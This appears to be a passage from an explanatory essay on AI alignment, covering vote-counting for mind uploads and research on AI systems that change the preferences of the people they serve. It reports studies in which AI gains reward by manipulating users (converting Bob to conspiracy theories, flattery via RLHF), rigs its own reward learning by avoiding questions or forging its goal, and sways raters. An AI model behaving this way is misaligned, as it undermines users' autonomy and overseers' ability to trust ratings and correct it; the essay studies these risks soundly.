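Under the distinct-experience rule, Anna's uploads together count as 1.5 people of their age, because they have 102 distinct years of experience (34 shared and 68 separate), while an ordinary 68-year-old has 68.

Giving each original person one vote to be split among their copies seems hard on the copies. Two copies may have become a surgeon and a monk who agree about nothing, yet each has half a vote for life. Identical twins also begin as one embryo that splits, and nobody suggests halving their votes. The difference is practical. People can't produce twins in bulk to win an election, so the law has never needed to discourage it.

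If the rule exists to prevent people from manufacturing votes, it can be relaxed where that is unlikely. RogerDearnaley tests any new way of making voters by asking whether it is faster, cheaper or more predictable than raising a child. Anna's uploads might pass if each had supported itself for decades and diverged from the others. A waiting period alone wouldn't be enough, because a trillion copies of Dr. Evil could all wait eighteen years at the same time.

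Merging creates the opposite temptation. Wei Dai recalls an old puzzle about sharing a pie. If three people divide it equally, Zaire gets a third. If he first splits into two people, each of them gets a quarter, and when they merge again Zaire has half the pie. Giving each original person one share prevents this, since the two people Zaire became would divide a third between them. The number of shares stays the same however often people split or merge, so nobody can gain by doing either.

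Any rule that counts minds as they are now must also decide when two merging minds have become one, and that question may have no answer. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, argue that a system might contain one and a third conscious subjects, or have no definite number. They use "conscious subject" to mean a set of experiences that someone has together, such as tasting a biscuit while remembering childhood.

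On several leading theories, whatever joins experiences together comes in degrees. According to one, information is conscious when the brain makes it widely available to other processes. Two merging minds might share 10 percent of their information one day and 85 percent a month later, with no sharp point at which two subjects became one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson also mention the Hogan twins, who are joined at the head and whose brains overlap. Each twin can report what the other senses, but they have different personalities. An AI serving the twins would do better to ask each of them what she wants than to calculate how many subjects they are.

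### Shares by convention

Wei Dai's criticism went beyond CEV. In the discussion, he said he increasingly suspected that preference utilitarianism, the theory that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible overall, is seriously wrong. CEV shares two of its principles, that we should give people what they want rather than what we think is good for them, and that we should weigh everyone equally when they want different things. Dr. Evil exploits both, since a designer who accepts them can't object to what Dr. Evil's copies want or to how much weight they get.

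A preference utilitarian can accept the result. Alexander did at first, writing that once most conscious beings are copies of Dr. Evil, it really is important to give him what he wants. Bostrom and Shulman's claim that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience also supports accepting it. In the discussion, Shulman added that theories that add up pleasure face a similar problem, as does any method that involves counting people. Another commenter concluded that all such theories appear doomed.

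One reply is that institutions can set people's shares by convention. The voting age of eighteen, for example, is a convention rather than a discovery about when adulthood begins. A commenter on *3. Uploading* observed that no election lets every human vote, since age, membership and the accident of birth always restrict who can. Bostrom and Shulman hold that there can be good practical reasons to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if they have the same moral status as everyone else. They argue that once people can mass-produce minds that support any cause, a democracy must either regulate this or give up one person, one vote in its present form.

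Dividing one person's share among their copies works well for votes and for people's say in what an AI does, but badly for suffering. RogerDearnaley would have a person's copies share one unit of moral worth as well as one vote, so torturing a thousand copies of Anna would count as no worse than torturing one. If each copy feels the pain, that is very hard to believe. An AI should divide Anna's vote among her copies but try to protect every one of them from pain.

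A preference utilitarian can't easily draw that distinction, because under this theory a copy's wish to avoid pain and its wish about the town's power supply count for the same reason. The appeal to convention therefore gives designers a usable rule but doesn't resolve Wei Dai's doubts about the theory.

The copies might also ask why they should accept a convention that others made before they existed. RogerDearnaley thinks technologically advanced societies have to treat people fairly, because even a few angry and skilled people could do enormous damage. The commenter replied that whoever runs the hardware could switch off troublesome uploads, or copy them less often. If so, the copies' acceptance of their fraction of a vote would be no evidence that it was fair.

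## When the AI itself changes the people it serves

An AI might be able to make people accept an unfair arrangement without threats, by changing what they want. This differs from other ways of altering a mind because the AI itself can gain from the change. The drug that made the Swiss businessman generous gained nothing from his generosity, and Karl was cheating the town's AI when he drugged his neighbours to get a swimming pool. But if developers measure an AI's success by how satisfied people are, the AI scores higher when it makes people easier to please.

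*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her and helps her order fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the first instruction.

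This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever behaviour scores well, and one way to score well is to change the person who gives the scores. The same incentive would lead Rosa's AI to adjust her implant until she preferred solitude. Evolved-values learning is an attempt to limit the effects of this incentive.

### A model in which preferences can move

Most alignment methods represent what a person wants as a single fixed reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing that might happen. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process and write it as

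M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, Rθ⟩.

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in, each written θ. A cognitive state includes anything that affects her judgements, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T gives the probability of each possible next state of the world and next θ, given the current ones and the AI's action.
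- Rθ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person, when in cognitive state θ, gives to the AI's taking action a and moving the world from s to s′.

T is the important part because it makes the next θ depend partly on the AI's action. The AI can therefore change the person who will judge its later actions.

Carroll and colleagues say that an AI influences someone if her cognitive states are likely to develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing. This definition covers accidental influence as well as deliberate manipulation, and good teaching as well as propaganda. It doesn't determine which influence is acceptable, so a designer still has to choose whose reward function will score the AI's actions.

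### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next time step, and a step without them turns him back. Bob gives these scores to the AI's actions:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

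Suppose each step is a day and the AI plans for five days. If it shows Bob conspiracy theories every day, he is his usual self on the first day and a conspiracy theorist on the other four. The best plan depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Whose preferences count | Do nothing for five days | Show theories for five days | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: Bob on day one | 5 × 10 = 50 | 5 × −100 = −500 | Do nothing |
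| Current: Bob on each day | 5 × 10 = 50 | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | Show theories |
| Final: Bob at the end | 5 × 10 = 50 | 5 × 100 = 500 | Show theories |
| All: no possible Bob may be worse off than if the AI did nothing | Allowed | Forbidden, since present Bob prefers 50 to −500 | Do nothing |

The first three objectives add up the same terms and differ only in the subscript. Rθ₀ stands for his initial preferences, Rθₜ for his preferences on day t, and Rθ_H for his preferences at the end, after H days.

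If the AI judges by Bob's current preferences, converting him is worthwhile when it plans at least three days ahead, because it then has time to recover the 100 points it loses on the first day. Judging by his final preferences is worse, because the converted Bob gives the conversion itself a score of 100, which makes converting him worthwhile even if the AI plans for a single day.

Carroll and colleagues call their version of the last objective ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A plan π passes only if

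EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could reach,

where EUθ is the total score that θ expects to give. Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for one θ without making it worse for another.

### Undue influence and excessive caution

Some existing systems are trained on objectives similar to those that would convert Bob. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time count each click as the user makes it, so they roughly follow current preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to following final preferences, because raters judge a chatbot's answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may explain why chatbots flatter people, since an answer can get a high rating by changing the rater's opinion of it.

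If an AI follows Bob's initial preferences, it can't directly improve its score by changing them. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts, it will keep him one, and if he recovers, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". Initial preferences can also reward the AI for changing somebody. In a case they adapt from Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet, though the life would make him unhappy. An AI that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he comes to hate it.

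Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. It protects Bob, because the gains from converting him come later, but it encourages clickbait, which pleases users immediately and later destroys their trust in the system's recommendations. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid this.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One scores the AI by the preferences the person would have had without it, and another privileges a single set of preferences that the designer considers correct, as coherent extrapolated volition does. Under either one, the AI can still push Derek into poetry. The two most cautious objectives are ParetoUD and a rule that forbids the AI from changing how anyone's preferences would otherwise develop. Both avoid harmful influence in every example, but in most examples they lead the AI to do nothing.

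Doing nothing is sometimes the wrong choice for an AI. Diana is lying tired on the couch, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has energy she favours nudging, even for times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob: 10 and −100 when she is tired, −100 and 100 when she is energetic. Under ParetoUD, the trainer therefore doesn't nudge her. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would be appalled if an AI converted Bob, but any rule based only on the scores must treat the two cases the same way.

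The designer therefore has to consider something besides the scores, such as whether the new state of mind rests on false beliefs. Learning people's preferences more accurately wouldn't remove this need, because Carroll and colleagues already assume that the AI knows every reward function and exactly how its actions change them.

### An AI that can't steer what it learns

Another approach is to remove the AI's reason for changing people. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider an AI that pursues its goal while still learning what that goal is. They compare it to a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, and medicine is worth only 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. If the child knows her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose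 her goal by choosing whom to ask, and she has a reason to ask her mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process "riggable".

A process is unriggable if nothing the AI does can shift the goal it expects, on average, to end up with. Suppose Rosa's AI thinks there is a 70 percent chance that she wants company. Asking her honestly may move this to 100 percent or to 0, but the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is still 70 percent. If the AI adjusts her implant before asking, it can expect her to say no. The adjustment lowers the average before she answers, so the process is riggable.

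This condition is not quite strong enough. In another example, an AI plays chess, and a coin toss decides both which colour it plays and which colour's victory is its goal. Before the toss, the AI can secretly swap the goals, so that it plays white with the goal of a black win, or the reverse. Each goal still has a 50 percent chance, so the process is unriggable, but the AI now only has to lose, which is much easier. Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer a stricter condition, "uninfluenceable", under which the goal depends only on facts about the world that the AI can discover but not alter.

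"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" tests these ideas with a simulated robot on a small grid. The robot could ask either parent whether to be a banker or a doctor, and the correct goal was whatever the mother would say. Collecting money was worth 10 under the banker goal, collecting a stethoscope was worth 1 under the doctor goal, and every move subtracted 0.1 from the score. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". The ordinary robot knew this, but its learning rule treated the two goals as equally likely until it asked. It therefore avoided both parents and took the money, expecting a score of 4.9. By the correct goal it scored −0.1, while an uninfluenceable robot fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. An assistant with a similar learning rule would have the same reason not to ask its user a question when it suspects the answer is no.

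Armstrong and colleagues show that a designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by tying the AI's goal to what would have happened without the AI. An AI told to pursue whatever goal is on a note that somebody will put in an envelope in an hour can write the note itself. Forging the note would gain it nothing if its goal were instead whatever somebody would have written had nobody switched the AI on.

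This protection requires developers to define rigorously in advance what counts as evidence about the goal, including ordinary terms such as "asking" and "parent". Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. A developer who wants to correct an AI's goal later therefore has to accept some risk that the AI will try to influence the corrections.

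Tying the goal to a world without the AI also excludes good influence. Suppose Rosa's AI persuades her to try a choir, and she discovers that she loves company. The AI would still have to follow the wishes of the Rosa who never had an AI, who might have stayed at home. The condition also doesn't fully protect people from being changed. The AI can't gain a more convenient goal by changing them, but it may still change them to achieve the goal it has, as it would if Derek had wanted to be a poet before he met it.

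### Limits on how preferences change

If influence is unavoidable and sometimes welcome, a designer could regulate it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose this in *Constructive Alignment* because they think people form their preferences partly by interacting with other people and with tools. They also object that doing nothing always passes the ParetoUD test, so in practice an AI following the test would often do nothing.

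They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. Their model also tracks the person's beliefs, and it separates what the AI does from how its designers have it present information and ask questions. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** The AI may cause only a limited amount of conflict between the layers, added up over time. A job that someone took to support her family can come to damage her family life, and the AI should help her notice.
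- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back from the end of the period, the person must not regret too much of what happened.
- **Bounded influence.** The AI may move her preferences only so far from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.
- **Epistemic integrity.** On average, the AI must not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
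- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

These constraints can separate Bob's case from Diana's, which the scores alone could not. Converting Bob would pass reflective endorsement, because he would look back on it with a conspiracy theorist's preferences. That test therefore has the same weakness as judging by final preferences. But converting him violates epistemic integrity because his new preferences rest on false beliefs, while nudging Diana doesn't make her believe anything false.

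Other changes involve no factual error. Someone who swaps Lena's love of sailing for a love of chess needn't tell her anything untrue, so bounded influence has to do most of the work there, and the formula for it has an odd consequence. At each moment t, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance Δ(t) between the person's expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline. They cap Δ(t) at every moment, and they also cap the total,

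Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B.

Suppose the budget B is 100 and t counts days. If an AI gives a child a lasting love of music that moves her one unit from the baseline, it will exceed the budget in the fourth month. If it pushes her ten units towards panic-buying for a week, it will use only 70 units, so the budget alone would permit it. The cap on Δ(t) could forbid the panic-buying, and a human music teacher would be a fairer baseline for the first case. But choosing those figures and baselines means deciding which changes are good.

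Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this. They leave designers to decide how to define the layers, how to measure distance, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. They also say that a baseline of no intervention doesn't suit people whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

### Opinions that arrive with the autocomplete

These models matter more because several recent experiments show that AI systems can change people's minds. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) had 2,582 people write short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, and others received autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had slanted. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which reported the published version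 in March 2026, people who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of those who had the AI's help called it reasonable and balanced, and a disclaimer about possible mistakes did not prevent the shift.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how an opinionated AI assistant influences people's writing. They showed 19 people replays of their own sessions with the assistant, asked what they had been thinking, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared when writers paused, typically for about two seconds, often before they had worked out what to say. Writers then judged and developed the AI's idea instead of searching for their own. Topics the AI suggested were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even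 after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

Conversation with an AI can also change what people think. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports British experiments in which talking with an AI instructed to persuade was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive, depending on the model, than reading a fixed message from an AI. A month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained.

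*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gives a reason not to exaggerate how much an AI can change people's opinions. For eight weeks, an AI covertly tried to move people's views, mainly on a universal basic income, which the researchers chose partly because it comes up easily in conversation. They estimate that this would have shifted a vote on the policy by about 1 percentage point, but they could not distinguish the effect from zero. Among 1,406 participants, a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them moved opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about ten times as much as the covert campaign. The researchers note that a different model or different instructions might have made the covert version more effective.

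Secrecy therefore doesn't seem to make AI influence strong. The autocomplete was also covert, but it reached people while they were writing an opinion on the very question the researchers then asked about, whereas the eight-week campaign worked through chats on other subjects. If that difference matters, an AI should be most careful about its influence when somebody asks for help deciding what to think. Such influence may also fade. If the half-point effect of an open conversation wore off at the rate seen in the British experiment, about 0.2 points would be left after a month.

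### Users who prefer the AI's version

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary assistants which, unlike the slanted ones, had no instructions to push a view. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's rating, notes or paragraph, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23 percent of the time. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63 percent of cases, most often because they thought it expressed their opinion better.

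About 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones an AI had helped with. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme. Warning a new group about this did not change how often they edited the text or how often they preferred it. Röttger and colleagues reduced the exaggeration by training a system to select more faithful drafts, but users liked those drafts less.

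An AI that read these paragraphs to learn what people want would conclude that the public's views are more extreme and more uniform than they are. People approve the text without editing it, so the error remains.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar conflict in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai. Some users had the assistant write emotionally important messages and seemed to send them word for word. Others got firm moral judgements of people the assistant had never met. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with a greater risk of distorting their beliefs or leading them to act against their own values. Sharma and colleagues measured this potential for harm, not how often harm followed. Even so, a developer who trained an assistant on such ratings would reward it for taking over users' judgement, even if the company's published rules told it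 not to steer them.

### Replies from an implant, ratings from a machine

For some people, having an AI do some of the writing is the only practical way to keep up a conversation. Bradford Smith, who has motor neurone disease and can't speak, controls a computer through a Neuralink brain implant. In 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported that he used the chatbot Grok to draft some of his replies. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith chose the chatbot's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots, which he found creative and funny. He has said he takes responsibility for what he posts.

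AI help is harder to defend when somebody is paying for a human opinion. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West hired online workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33 to 46 percent of them had used a language model. Developers who collect preference ratings rely on similar workers. If some of them ask a chatbot which answer is better, developers will train the next model partly on a chatbot's choices while believing that people made them.

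This can happen even when raters don't hand over the whole job. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on about 33 percent of the trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs, and on 0.3 percent of those where it matched.

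Suppose 100 raters comparing two chatbot answers behaved the same way. Sixty prefer answer A, but an AI tells all 100 that B is better. About 20 of the 60 switch, so B wins 60 to 40. The developer then trains the chatbot to give more answers like B, though most raters preferred A before they heard from the AI. People may defer to an AI less about which answer they like than about blurry emotional impressions, but a much smaller shift could still decide a close comparison.

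### Otto's notebook and the extended mind

There is a serious argument that an assistant's help doesn't make a view any less the user's own. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in his notebook, and Inga, who remembers it. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he has a belief about the address even before he looks it up. In their view, something outside the head is part of a person's mind if it does what we would call thinking if it happened inside the head.

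By this reasoning, a woman who always thinks with an assistant is a larger system that includes the assistant, and the opinion they reach together is hers. A designer who discounted that opinion would be like someone who discounted a patient's memory because it is on paper. The argument is especially strong for Smith. If an AI ignored every message a chatbot had helped him write, he would lose much of his say because of his disability.

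Clark and Chalmers set conditions, however. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. They also suggest, less firmly, that he must have consciously accepted the information in the past. A phone assistant can meet the first three conditions, and Röttger's writers, who left most of the AI's text unchanged, came close to automatic trust. But the assistant often supplies opinions its user has never considered, whereas Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself.

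The opposing worry is that the AI ends up deferring to itself. Suppose the town's planning AI and the residents' personal assistants run on the same model, which slightly favours swimming pools. Ines asks her assistant what the town needs, adopts its answer and sends it to the planning AI as her preference. The planning AI then builds a pool to satisfy a preference that Ines got from the same model.

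Accepting the extended mind doesn't remove this worry. If the assistant is part of Ines's mind, a company that retrains it overnight has altered her mind without asking her, much as Omar's brother did when he secretly had the implant fitted. The people who most firmly believe that assistants are parts of us therefore have the most reason to object when somebody else can edit those assistants.

### Telling a tool from a ventriloquist

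So whether the assistant counts as part of Ines matters less than three facts about it: who controls it, whether she can drop it, and whether her view survives without it. The usual answers differ a good deal from one case to another:

| | Who controls the tool | Can the user drop it? | Does the view survive without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Otto | Only by losing much of his memory | Often not, but he wrote it down himself |
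| Smith's drafted replies | The chatbot's developer, though Smith chooses what to send | Yes, but conversation becomes much slower | He can check by writing a reply unaided |
| Opinions formed with slanted autocomplete | Whoever slanted it | Yes | Unknown; some effects of AI persuasion last a month or more |
| A rater who copies a chatbot's verdict | The chatbot's developer | Yes | There may be no view of the rater's own |

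Control is the most informative of the three. If Ines can choose her assistant's instructions and refuse its updates, she is at least partly responsible for its slant. If the company that runs it also benefits from her answer, the AI has reason to check with her again. The conflict of interest is direct in the raters' case, because a developer may be collecting ratings of its chatbot that the chatbot itself has influenced.

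A user who can stop using a tool isn't trapped by it, but people rarely give up a tool whose influence they haven't noticed. People can also depend on a tool and still hold views of their own. Smith relies heavily on his equipment and may still know exactly what he wants to say.

The third fact needs the most care, because a view can outlast the tool that produced it. The people who still held part of their new opinion a month after talking to an AI did so without a chatbot prompting them. Some may have heard a good argument and others a misleading one, and we can't tell which from the fact that the opinion lasted. But if a view disappears as soon as the assistant is gone, an AI has good reason not to treat it as settled.

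An AI can make this easier by asking for people's views before giving its own. Mor Naaman, one of the autocomplete researchers, told Science News that he writes down his thoughts before turning to AI, so that he knows the idea started with him. Developers could also collect raters' judgements before showing them a machine's. For someone like Smith, who may find writing without help exhausting, the AI could offer drafts from two models with opposite leanings. If he picks the same side regardless of which model words it better, the opinion is probably his own.
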